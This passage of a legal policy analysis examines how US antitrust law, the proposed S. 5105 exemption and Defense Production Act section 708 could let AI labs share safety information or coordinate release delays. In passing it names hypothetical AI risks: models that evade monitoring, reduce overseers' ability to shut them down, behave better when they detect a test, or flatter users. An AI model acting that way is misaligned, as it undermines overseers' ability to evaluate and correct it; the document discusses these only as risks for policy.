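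### Registering a joint research venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research two advantages. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, whether or not its members have notified anyone. If the members notify DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. Both advantages apply to federal and state antitrust claims. The agencies publish a short notice about the venture, but the venture does not need their approval.

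In the earlier example of ten million subscribers who lost $60 million, registration would cut the award from $180 million to $60 million. The subscribers could still sue and demand documents, but they might have to pay the labs' legal fees if their suit was frivolous. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notice, so the labs would have to file again if they expanded the project.

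*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify under the Act, because its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Agreement B is the clearest case. If the labs registered it, they would get protection that survives a change of government, and they would not have to show their business plans to a prosecutor. They could still ask for a business review letter later.

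The Act does not protect agreement E, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes promises not to carry out other research, so the labs could not protect a pause by attaching it to a joint project. Holland & Knight therefore calls the Act's protection for pacing agreements partial. The Act might protect only part of agreement D. The labs could register the work of designing and running the checkpoint test, but they would probably still risk treble damages for promising to withhold a model that failed.

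### What enforcers and experts said in 2026

Current and former heads of the antitrust agencies joined the debate within days of Amodei's September essay, and none supported an exemption. On 15 September Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the companies would be keeping newcomers out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Mondaq also quotes Kanter as saying AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products.

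Kanter is right that a careful lab can make a safe product alone, but he does not answer the labs' complaint that a careful lab loses customers to a careless one. Khan's argument has a similar weakness, because laws on defective products work mainly after somebody has been hurt. As heads of the two agencies, she and Kanter also withdrew the 2000 guidelines, which were the main official explanation of how existing law applies when competitors work together.

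On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, made a more practical offer. He said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one. Woodward had taken direct control of the Antitrust Division in June without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI threats. Ferguson had objected to an exemption but had wanted guidelines all along, so the two agencies might well be able to agree on an update.

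By early December, DOJ had published neither an update nor a letter on AI safety, and no lab had disclosed a request for a letter. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached federal regulators by October, but about a broad exemption, which regulators have no power to grant. A lab may have applied without disclosing it, because DOJ publishes a request only when it acts on it. OpenAI has little reason to apply, since it believes its present talks need no clearance. The slowdown that Anthropic wants is the kind of agreement DOJ is least likely to clear.

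For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that such firms need no exemption but that guidance would be welcome. The Chamber did not report how many experts replied, so the result is only a rough indication of professional opinion.

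One expert wanted prompt business review letters and FTC opinions, and noted that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought a letter suited the problem well but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. A respondent who preferred guidance to a statute pointed out that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily, which is good for policy but bad for a company planning a two-year project.

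That respondent also argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, the agencies could explain how companies can lawfully share warnings or run joint tests, but they could not make a pause lawful. The remedy most of the panel preferred would then do little to help companies agree to the slowdown the panel was asked about.

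### What clearance leaves open

A lab with a favourable letter is fairly safe from prosecution. As of 2010, the division had never brought a criminal case over conduct it had said it did not intend to challenge, when the applicant had disclosed everything. This matters to executives, who can go to prison for price fixing and similar offences. Protection from a civil suit by DOJ is weaker, because the letter states the division's intention only as of the day it is signed. A paper on the website Patently-O (2013) cites *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* (1962), in which a federal court in Rhode Island held that a present intention not to act is not the same as future immunity.

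DOJ withdrew a business review letter on 5 August 2026, four weeks after inviting new applications. In the letter, issued in 1987, DOJ had stated that it had no current intention to sue Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. DOJ's *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm* explains that ISS had since moved into corporate consulting, which the letter did not cover, and that the letter no longer reflected the Antitrust Division's view of the business. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) treats the invitation and the withdrawal as together showing the value and limits of such guidance.

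The ISS letter lasted 39 years, but AI labs change their products quickly, and a letter about testing chatbots might not cover tests of autonomous agents a year later. The labs should ask for a new letter whenever their work goes beyond what the old one covers. A new head of the division may also take a different view, and Woodward is the third person to run it since the spring of 2025.

The ISS announcement makes clearance for a pause look less likely. In it, DOJ repeated that its safe harbours for passive investors do not protect those who use shares in competing companies to encourage market-wide cuts in output. DOJ referred to *Texas v. BlackRock*, a case about investors accused of discouraging coal production, in which both agencies filed a statement in 2025. A pause would also be a market-wide cut in output for a public purpose, so DOJ would have to explain why it treated AI differently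 from coal if it cleared one.

State attorneys general can sue regardless of what DOJ decides. Early in 2026, DOJ settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued without it. In April, Semafor reported, a federal jury found that the company had broken the law. States that disagreed with a DOJ letter to the AI labs could likewise sue despite it.

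Clearance from the agencies does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A judge may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, especially on agreements A and B, but even a letter clearing agreement E would not reduce the treble damages that subscribers could claim.

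## Writing a narrow antitrust waiver into law

A statute, unlike an agency letter, can bind private plaintiffs and courts as well as federal enforcers. Congress already has a bill before it, S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced it on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver, and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) led it in the House. The bill would let companies share information about certain AI dangers and agree to delay or limit their models. Its supporters talk mostly about information sharing, but a joint slowdown would depend on the clause about delays.

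### What the bill would allow

The exemption applies to six kinds of risk:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, copies, builds or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
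4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, an auditor or a government to oversee it, contain it or switch it off.
5. AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Outsiders gain unauthorised access to AI, and this creates one of the other risks or benefits one of the four countries.

The definition covers the "potential" for these harms, so the labs would not have to wait for an accident. It leaves out many ordinary harms, such as fraud, bad medical advice and chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness.

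Any two or more "non-Federal entities" could cooperate under the bill. The term comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and covers companies, non-profits and state governments but not foreign powers. A small developer or an outside auditor would therefore have the same protection as Google. Senator Adam Schiff's office says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the bill covers coordination through bodies such as CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum, although the text names neither and does not appoint anyone to convene the participants.

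Companies could exchange information and "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. If South found a dangerous flaw in its model, North could lend it engineers and computing time. A company that receives help must use it for security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses, so South's safety team could not simply pass North's test results to its product team.

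The clause on delays is much broader than the word "narrow" suggests. Companies could agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not need a reply. Four labs could stop training within hours of filing the notice, which would be valuable in an emergency, but the department would not have reviewed the notice by the time they stopped.

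The department could use the notice only to seek an injunction, and would have to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for it. This partly answers the worry that the June export controls raised, because the Commerce Secretary could not lawfully use South's notice as grounds for restricting South's model. But the bill sets no specific penalty for breaking this rule. Subscribers who sued could probably still get a copy from the labs, which would need the notice for their own defence.

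### What the companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relies on it must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill still treats a purpose as "exclusive" if no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes.

Mixed motives could still defeat the defence. Suppose North agrees to a sixty-day delay because its new model can write working cyberattacks, and its finance chief remarks in an email that the delay will also save $300 million. A judge or jury would have to decide whether the saving was a substantial reason for the delay. If it was, North would lose the exemption and face treble damages.

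Plaintiffs would normally see much of the companies' internal correspondence before a court settled that question. The bill would therefore reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit more than the cost of fighting one. In the assurance game described earlier, an expected legal loss of half a point raised the confidence each company needed in its rival from 75% to about 86%. If the bill cut the expected loss to a tenth of a point, the required confidence would fall to about 77%.

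The defence would also work against most state antitrust claims. S. 5105 takes its definition of antitrust laws from the 2015 Act, which includes state antitrust laws as far as they are consistent with federal law. Lawyers could argue over whether that covers a state law stricter than the federal one. The definition leaves out consumer-protection law, so a subscriber might still sue a lab for misleading customers about how quickly its models would improve.

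### What would stay illegal

The bill's information-sharing clause preserves the bans on price fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanging prices or costs. This list applies only to that clause and does not cover agreements to delay, although Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes the prohibitions as if they covered the whole bill.

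Labs could not use the gap to fix prices, because an agreement on prices neither delays nor limits AI. It is less clear whether they could use it to organize a boycott. If the four labs agreed to cut off a customer they considered dangerous, they would be limiting the "use" of AI, and the case would depend only on their purpose. A drafter could close the gap by applying the list to delays too and stating that the delay itself is not a boycott.

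The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies could not prove their purpose, or if the government could show that their conduct was "reasonably likely" to increase the covered risks overall. An administration that disliked pacing could use the second ground. The first covered risk includes dangerous AI that China develops, so government lawyers could argue that an American pause increases that risk by giving Chinese labs time to catch up. If the court agreed, the American labs would have to resume competing, though they would probably owe no damages for the time they had already paused.

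### The 2015 law and Latta's amendment

The sponsors of S. 5105 say it follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Latta offered an earlier version on 18 June as an amendment, apparently to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | 2015 Act | Latta's amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing it protects | Signs of cyberattacks, defensive measures and related help | Information and help about six AI risks | Nearly the same |
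| Delays it protects | None | Exchanges of information and help to coordinate a delay | Agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Advance notice of a delay | Does not arise | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division |
| Special grounds for an injunction | None | Either agency decides that the companies lack good faith or are acting in an unreasonably anticompetitive way | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General proves that overall risk would rise |
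| Expiry date | Ten years after enactment, since extended | None | None |

Latta's amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, but it did not clearly protect the delay itself. The Senate version removes that doubt by letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements". It therefore covers what companies do after their conversations, while the waiver Amodei requested in September was for the conversations themselves.

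The June text also gave the agencies more control. Companies would lose their immunity if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Since almost any joint pause reduces competition, a sceptical FTC chairman could have withdrawn their immunity whenever he thought a pause unreasonable. S. 5105 gives the FTC no role and requires the government to persuade a judge.

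The 2015 Act is a weaker precedent than the sponsors suggest. Its exemption, which Felstead quotes, lets private companies exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" and help each other with cyber threats, but it does not let them hold back products. It also does not protect exchanges of customer lists or of information about future competitive planning. S. 5105 leaves both out of its own list of unprotected conduct. That omission makes sense for coordinated delays, which labs can hardly arrange without discussing dates, but it makes less sense for ordinary warnings.

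Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions attached to spending bills, including one that ran to 30 September 2026. Companies should check that an extension is in force before relying on the Act. S. 5105 borrows several definitions from the Act, so its drafters should write them out in full.

### Agreements A to E under the bill

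The table applies S. 5105 to the five draft agreements between North, South, East and West. No court has interpreted the text, so the results are again predictions.

| Agreement | Would the bill protect it? | Words that decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| A. Threat and incident data | Yes, for the six risks | "exchange information or assistance" |
| B. Joint safety testing | Yes, including tests of unreleased models | "evaluating, testing, analyzing" |
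| C. Common safety standard | Yes for drafting it; a promise to follow it may need notice | "otherwise limiting the release" |
| D. Capability checkpoints | Yes, with notice | "delaying or otherwise limiting" |
| E. Compute cap or pause | Possibly, if the labs tie it to a particular danger | "specific covered artificial intelligence security risk" |

The waiver would help Agreement A most in areas that the 2014 policy statement does not cover. A lab could warn the others that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, which falls under the second risk. It could also report that a model behaves better when it detects a test, which falls under the fourth because it makes the model harder to evaluate. A lab that wanted to report that its chatbot flattered unhappy users would have to rely on existing law, under which the risk of losing a lawsuit is already low.

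The bill would remove most of the extra legal risk in agreement B, since a lab could hand over an unreleased model as "data" or "software". The labs would need to keep the results away from staff who plan products, and either limit the tests to covered risks or run tests for other risks as a separate project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

Agreement C is harder to classify because the bill does not mention standards. Even so, Google's John Connell praised the bill for letting companies collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". Labs that jointly draft a test for biological risks are exchanging information for a covered purpose. If they also promise not to release a model until they have run the test on it, they are limiting its release and should notify DOJ.

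The bill would protect agreement D if each lab promised to hold back its own failed models. It would also protect the riskier design, in which North's failure stops all four labs, even though a court today might condemn that design per se. The bill does not settle when the labs must give notice, because they sign the agreement months before any model fails. A careful lawyer would file notice at signing, with a description of the test, and again when a failure triggered a delay.

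The words "development" and "training" cover Agreement E, so the bill could protect even a pause. Suppose the four labs find that their models can design better successors with little human help, and that the successors evade monitoring. The labs notify DOJ and stop training for six months while they build better monitors. They would have a strong claim to the exemption under the fifth risk. The claim would be weak for an open-ended cap meant to give society time to adjust, because such a cap isn't tied to a specific danger. A cap would also save each lab a lot of money, and plaintiffs would argue that the saving was a substantial motive.

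### Where the bill stands in December 2026

S. 5105 is most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon among the bill's technology provisions, but no antitrust exemption. Latta helped introduce the separate bill the next day, which suggests that his amendment had not succeeded. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, so leaders of the two chambers later negotiated a combined text.

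That text was close to release in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators had agreed by 3 December to attach three bills restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, but it doesn't mention an antitrust exemption. The package could still include one, since the chip measures were bigger news, but the labs should assume they have no exemption until they find the clause in the published text.

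If S. 5105 is left out of the defence bill, it will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Because the bill has sponsors from both parties, it could well return, though perhaps with different conditions.

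### The case for the bill

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest legal argument for S. 5105. Its authors drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. The article argues that uncertainty deters companies even from lawful cooperation. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a rival's model needs to call the rival quickly, but the company's lawyers may need weeks to assess the call. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not help much because it suits formal contracts better than urgent calls.

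Supporters of a waiver have their best example in distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each American lab sees only part of such a campaign. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

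Distillation also gives the labs a reason to delay releases together. Suppose North offers a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted customers, while South releases an equally capable one to everybody. A Chinese lab can distil South's model, so North's restraint achieves little. If both labs restrict access for three months, they may delay the Chinese lab by most of that time. Without an exemption, such an agreement looks like an output restriction under antitrust law.

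The article also describes how the government might benefit. The June executive order provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. If several labs were willing to give officials 90 days, each might still not offer that alone, because it would lose sales to the others. They could offer the longer review together under S. 5105.

Experience with cybersecurity supports part of this argument. DOJ and the FTC issued a reassuring policy statement in April 2014, but Congress still saw a need to legislate 20 months later. Just Security concludes that guidance alone would again not be enough. This is a good argument for the sharing clause but a much weaker one for the clause on delays, since the 2015 Act has no such clause. Mondaq also warns that the cybersecurity model may not settle questions of pace or release timing.

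Supporters have largely avoided discussing that difference. Google, the trade groups for the software industry and app developers, and Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share warnings, all praise the bill for helping companies exchange information about threats. Gail Slater, a former head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, also endorsed it, calling the exemption well crafted to minimise the risk to competition when rivals share information. None of these supporters mentions joint delays in their published statements, and they might withdraw their support if the debate turned to a pause.

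Another reason to pass the bill, according to Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, is that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even people who think the companies exaggerate their legal worries could support the bill, because passing it would show whether antitrust law was really the obstacle.

### The case against a statutory exemption

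The simplest objection, made by several enforcers and most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel, is that nobody needs an exemption. That is largely true of agreements A and B but probably wrong for a pause. An exemption could also do harm, because a judge may infer that similar conduct outside it is illegal. Companies that share warnings about fraud could then be worse off than they are now. The bill needs a sentence stating that it does not change how courts treat cooperation outside its terms.

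Critics also fear that the exemption would gradually widen, and the drafts already show some widening. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute proposed to protect only the exchange of information and assistance. By June 2026 Latta's amendment protected talks about delays, and a month later S. 5105 protected the delays themselves. A defender could reply that each version also added conditions, including the notice and the strict test of purpose, but those conditions depend on somebody enforcing them. Because the notice is secret, if DOJ did nothing, the public might not learn of an agreement until customers noticed that new models had stopped appearing.

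A statute about AI may also date quickly. S. 5105 handles this fairly well because it defines most risks by their consequences and sets no thresholds for computing power, which better algorithms would soon make meaningless. It could still miss a danger that nobody expected in 2026, and Congress can take years to amend a law. An expiry date would force a review, but the law could then lapse, as the 2015 Act did. Congress could limit the harm by continuing to protect agreements that companies had signed and notified before the expiry date.

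The exemption could also protect a weak standard. Suppose North plans to test its next model for sixty days, but the four labs then agree that ten days are enough. They might call this a joint safety measure, but the exemption should not cover it, because the agreement does not delay or limit North's planned release. If the labs also promised to wait those ten days before release, however, they could file a notice and claim protection. The Attorney General could seek an injunction by showing that the agreement made the models more dangerous overall, but would have to know that North had planned a longer test. The bill could therefore require each lab to include its existing safety plans in the notice.

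Smaller companies have a different complaint. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports concern that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Just Security argues that small companies would benefit too, because they are least able to afford lengthy legal reviews. They would have the same right to cooperate, but the large labs would not have to invite them unless the mediator's invitation rule required it.

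### Felstead's alternatives

In 2025 Felstead called legislation the cleanest and most durable solution. He thought an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act had considerable merit. The other option he described was to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover safety pauses that respond to a defined danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and that companies agree to through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

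S. 5105 exempts a qualifying pause from antitrust law entirely. If Congress instead widened the research act, a court would still judge the pause by the rule of reason, and companies that had notified the agencies would pay only actual damages if they lost. Because of the *Professional Engineers* decision, Congress would also need to tell courts that they may count public safety as a benefit.

The earlier example of ten million subscribers who lost $60 million shows the trade-off. Under the wider research act, the labs would pay at most $60 million in damages. Under S. 5105, they would pay nothing if they proved their purpose, but $180 million if they failed and then lost the case. Suppose the subscribers were certain to win without the exemption and had an even chance under the rule of reason. The average award under the research act would then be $30 million, and S. 5105 would be cheaper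 for the labs on average only if they had more than a five-in-six chance of proving their purpose.

Congress could combine the two. Companies that gave proper notice but failed the strict test of purpose would pay actual damages instead of triple, so they would not lose all their protection over one careless email. In return, Congress could add the conditions Felstead proposed. It could limit each delay to 90 days unless DOJ agreed to extend it, and require a public summary that left out technical secrets.

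His two other proposals, business review letters and new agency guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, do not need Congress. He also suggested studying section 708 of the Defense Production Act further, which already provides an antitrust defence but requires the government to supervise the agreement.

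## Sponsoring a supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president invite companies, including competitors, to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence, and it gives those that take part a defence against antitrust lawsuits. Unlike an agency letter, this legal defence also works against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. One official fills all three of a mediator's roles by convening the companies, arranging their legal protection and overseeing what they do. But the labs have to negotiate in front of the antitrust agencies, and there can be no agreement unless the president wants one.

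### What the defence covers

Section 708 gives participants a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defence covers the agreement and what companies do in talks to develop it at the president's initiative, apparently even if the talks fail. This is close to the waiver for conversations that Amodei requested in September, and it needs no new law.

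Once an agreement is in force, the defence covers only conduct specified in the agreement or within its scope. Suppose agreement D obliges South to hold back a model that can break into computer systems unaided. If South and North also agree to delay a cheaper model that passed the test, they have no defence for that delay.

A lab that relies on the defence must prove that it followed the statute, the regulations and the agreement's own terms, but not that its motives were pure. A plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that the lab acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law, but an email about the money a delay would save probably would not show that. Section 708 is more favourable to the labs on this point than S. 5105.

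The lab must also prove that the president or his delegate authorised and "actively supervised" the agreement. Courts have rarely interpreted this phrase in section 708, and a judge might borrow from *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992). In that case, insurers had jointly set rates under state laws that let officials veto the rates. The Supreme Court held that this veto power was not active supervision if officials did not use it to review the rates. A sponsor who filed the labs' test results without reading them could likewise leave the labs open to antitrust claims.

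Section 708 also gives a lab a defence against a customer's claim if the lab broke the contract mainly because of something it did under the agreement in an emergency. The lab must still keep the customer's losses as low as it can.

### The procedure

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates these agreements. Its rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), call the official in charge of an agreement its "sponsor". The statute and the rules together require six steps:

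1. **Finding.** The president finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. He can delegate the later steps to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. **Consultation.** The sponsor sends the Attorney General and FEMA a proposal that names the participants and gives the facts behind the finding. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to approach them at all.
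3. **Meetings.** The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and then chairs it. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman attend or send delegates. Anyone interested may attend too, unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect classified information, trade secrets or other legally protected material. The sponsor keeps a verbatim transcript.
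4. **Approval.** The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must then find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. **Plans of action.** The participants adopt one or more documents setting out how they will carry out the agreement. Each plan needs the same certification and finding.
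6. **Expiry.** An agreement or plan lasts five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it. Either of them can end or change it sooner, and the defence then stops covering later conduct outside what remains.

The Attorney General's finding is probably the hardest step for agreement D. He would have to conclude that the labs could not achieve the same safety by sharing warnings and each deciding alone. The labs can point to the July petition, whose signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, but Anthropic's six-week delay this autumn is evidence against that claim. The need for this finding would also push the labs towards the milder design of agreement D, because the Attorney General would struggle to approve a rule under which North's failure stops all four labs if stopping only North would be enough.

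### What the labs give up

Participants must keep all records of carrying out the agreement, including their messages to each other, for five years, and must agree in writing to let the Attorney General and the FTC copy those records. A lab can meet the sponsor alone to hand over information about carrying out the agreement, but the sponsor must promptly send copies to the Attorney General, the FTC and FEMA. If South told the sponsor the longest delay it could accept, the officials who enforce antitrust law would learn it too, whereas an ordinary chair might keep it private. South can ask the sponsor to withhold trade secrets from the public, but not from those officials.

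The sponsor has to run these meetings, so the government cannot give that job to an independent chair. It could instead appoint an independent adviser to draft the safety test and explain it to the labs. The sponsor might be the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI, because that post requires Senate confirmation. The head of the institute would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, so the labs would need the department's written promise not to use what they disclosed.

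The sponsor cannot leave out awkward companies either. Participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or segment, so an agreement on frontier models would probably have to include Meta and SpaceXAI.

FEMA's rules also let any participant leave by giving the sponsor written notice. They override any conflicting term in an agreement, so a clause committing the labs to stay for 90 days would probably be void. The right to leave makes the agreement less secure, but a lab that leaves openly does less damage than one that cheats in secret, because the sponsor can warn the others the same day. This right comes from FEMA's rules, not the statute, so a department that wrote its own rules might be able to require longer notice. The Energy Department wrote its own in August 2025, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*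 (2025).

### Which parts of the Act lapse

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. A stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

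The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act. A sponsor could therefore begin a new agreement on 12 December even if Congress did not renew the Act. The section that defines "national defense" would expire, so a plaintiff might argue that a finding made during a lapse has no legal meaning. That argument is weak because the words have an ordinary meaning, but a careful president would sign the finding while the whole Act is in force.

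A long lapse would be unusual. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the expiring parts to September 2031. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the model for S. 5105, also expires on 11 December, and its antitrust exemption would lapse with it.

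### The pandemic agreement of August 2020

FEMA used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) set up a forum where companies that made or distributed medical supplies could share information with FEMA and coordinate who received scarce goods. The agreement covered only what was necessary to respond to a pandemic, and FEMA alone decided what was necessary, according to the Federal Register notice (2020).

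| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | The president delegates his section 708 powers over Covid-19 to two Cabinet secretaries, one of whom passes them to the head of FEMA |
| May 2020 | FEMA holds a virtual public meeting on its proposal |
| 17 August 2020 | FEMA publishes the agreement, and the Justice Department publishes the Attorney General's finding |
| 13 October 2020 | FEMA holds a meeting to carry out the agreement, part of it in public |
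| Early December 2020 | FEMA completes the first plan of action, for protective equipment |
| May 2021 | FEMA adds four plans, for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases |
| October 2021 | FEMA adds a sixth plan, for supply chains and transport |
| 17 August 2025 | The agreement expires unless extended |

The agreement took 143 days from the first delegation, and the first plan took more than eight months. Hospitals had run short of masks and gowns in March and April. FEMA could not wait that long, so it worked with five large distributors under a business review letter that the Justice Department issued on 4 April. The letter was enough because the distributors wanted to bring in more supplies, and courts rarely condemn efforts to do that. Labs that wanted to delay a model could not count on a similar letter while their sponsor worked through the section 708 procedure.

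The six plans gave the companies a legal basis for cooperation, but it is hard to tell how much extra equipment they brought to hospitals. Official reviews of FEMA's wider use of the Act were mixed. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress doubted FEMA was equipped to use these powers on its own or to coordinate other agencies. FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff, which may have confused the agencies it was meant to coordinate.

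Congress also had to wait for information. FEMA's *Defense Production Act Voluntary Agreement Report to Congress* (2021) covers 2020 but is dated 10 August 2021. An AI agreement would need faster reporting, because a lab might train and release a new model during a delay that long. It would also need a sponsor whose staff could interpret a safety test.

The public meeting in May 2020 drew a complaint from AdvaMed, which represents makers of medical devices and asked FEMA to include it as a party. MedTech Dive reports that a spokesperson promised to invite any relevant organisations. A government could prevent the same complaint from smaller AI developers by publishing its criterion for invitations.

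### The oil companies' agreement

American oil companies have had similar protection for about fifty years. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the main oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. The sharing would depend on companies that owned the tankers and knew where each cargo was, so they needed permission to exchange information.

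The oil agreement's antitrust defence comes from the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, not section 708. Congress wrote this separate defence for the IEA's work in December 1975, six days after it gave section 708 roughly its present form. The two laws have similar safeguards. The Energy Department announces meetings of the IEA's Industry Advisory Board, through which the companies give advice, and officials from the antitrust agencies can attend.

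A sponsor could copy two features of the agreement. It has a numerical trigger, with the sharing system applying when supplies fall by at least 7%, and the companies do their planning in normal times. Agreement D could likewise fix the test and the pass mark before any model fails. If the labs waited for an emergency, each would know whose model had failed and would argue for a rule that suited it.

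The oil agreement provides less evidence about whether such a plan works in a crisis. In 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022, IEA governments released oil from emergency stocks instead of using the sharing system. AI labs have no comparable reserve, so they would probably have to use their plan the first time a dangerous model failed the test. The oil companies also planned to move supplies to where they were needed, whereas the labs would promise to hold a product back.

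### Does AI danger meet the statutory test?

A finding can be short. President Trump's finding for munitions, made on 11 June 2026, takes up a few paragraphs in the Federal Register (2026). He cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and bottlenecks, without giving figures, and concluded that they "may impair" the supply of weapons.

A finding for agreement D could be just as brief. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and AI agents that can break into computer systems on their own could plausibly threaten both. The president could cite the July attack on Hugging Face even though it did little economic damage, because the statute requires only conditions that "may" pose a direct threat. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would also qualify fairly easily, but worries about unemployment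 or the speed of social change would not.

Subscribers would struggle to challenge the finding directly. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review the president's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act because the president is not an agency. Subscribers would do better to sue the labs and argue that the agreement went further than the finding justified.

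A low legal threshold attracts political criticism. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A finding limited to hacking and weapons would be easier to defend against this complaint than one about AI in general.

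### Can a power to expand supply support restraint?

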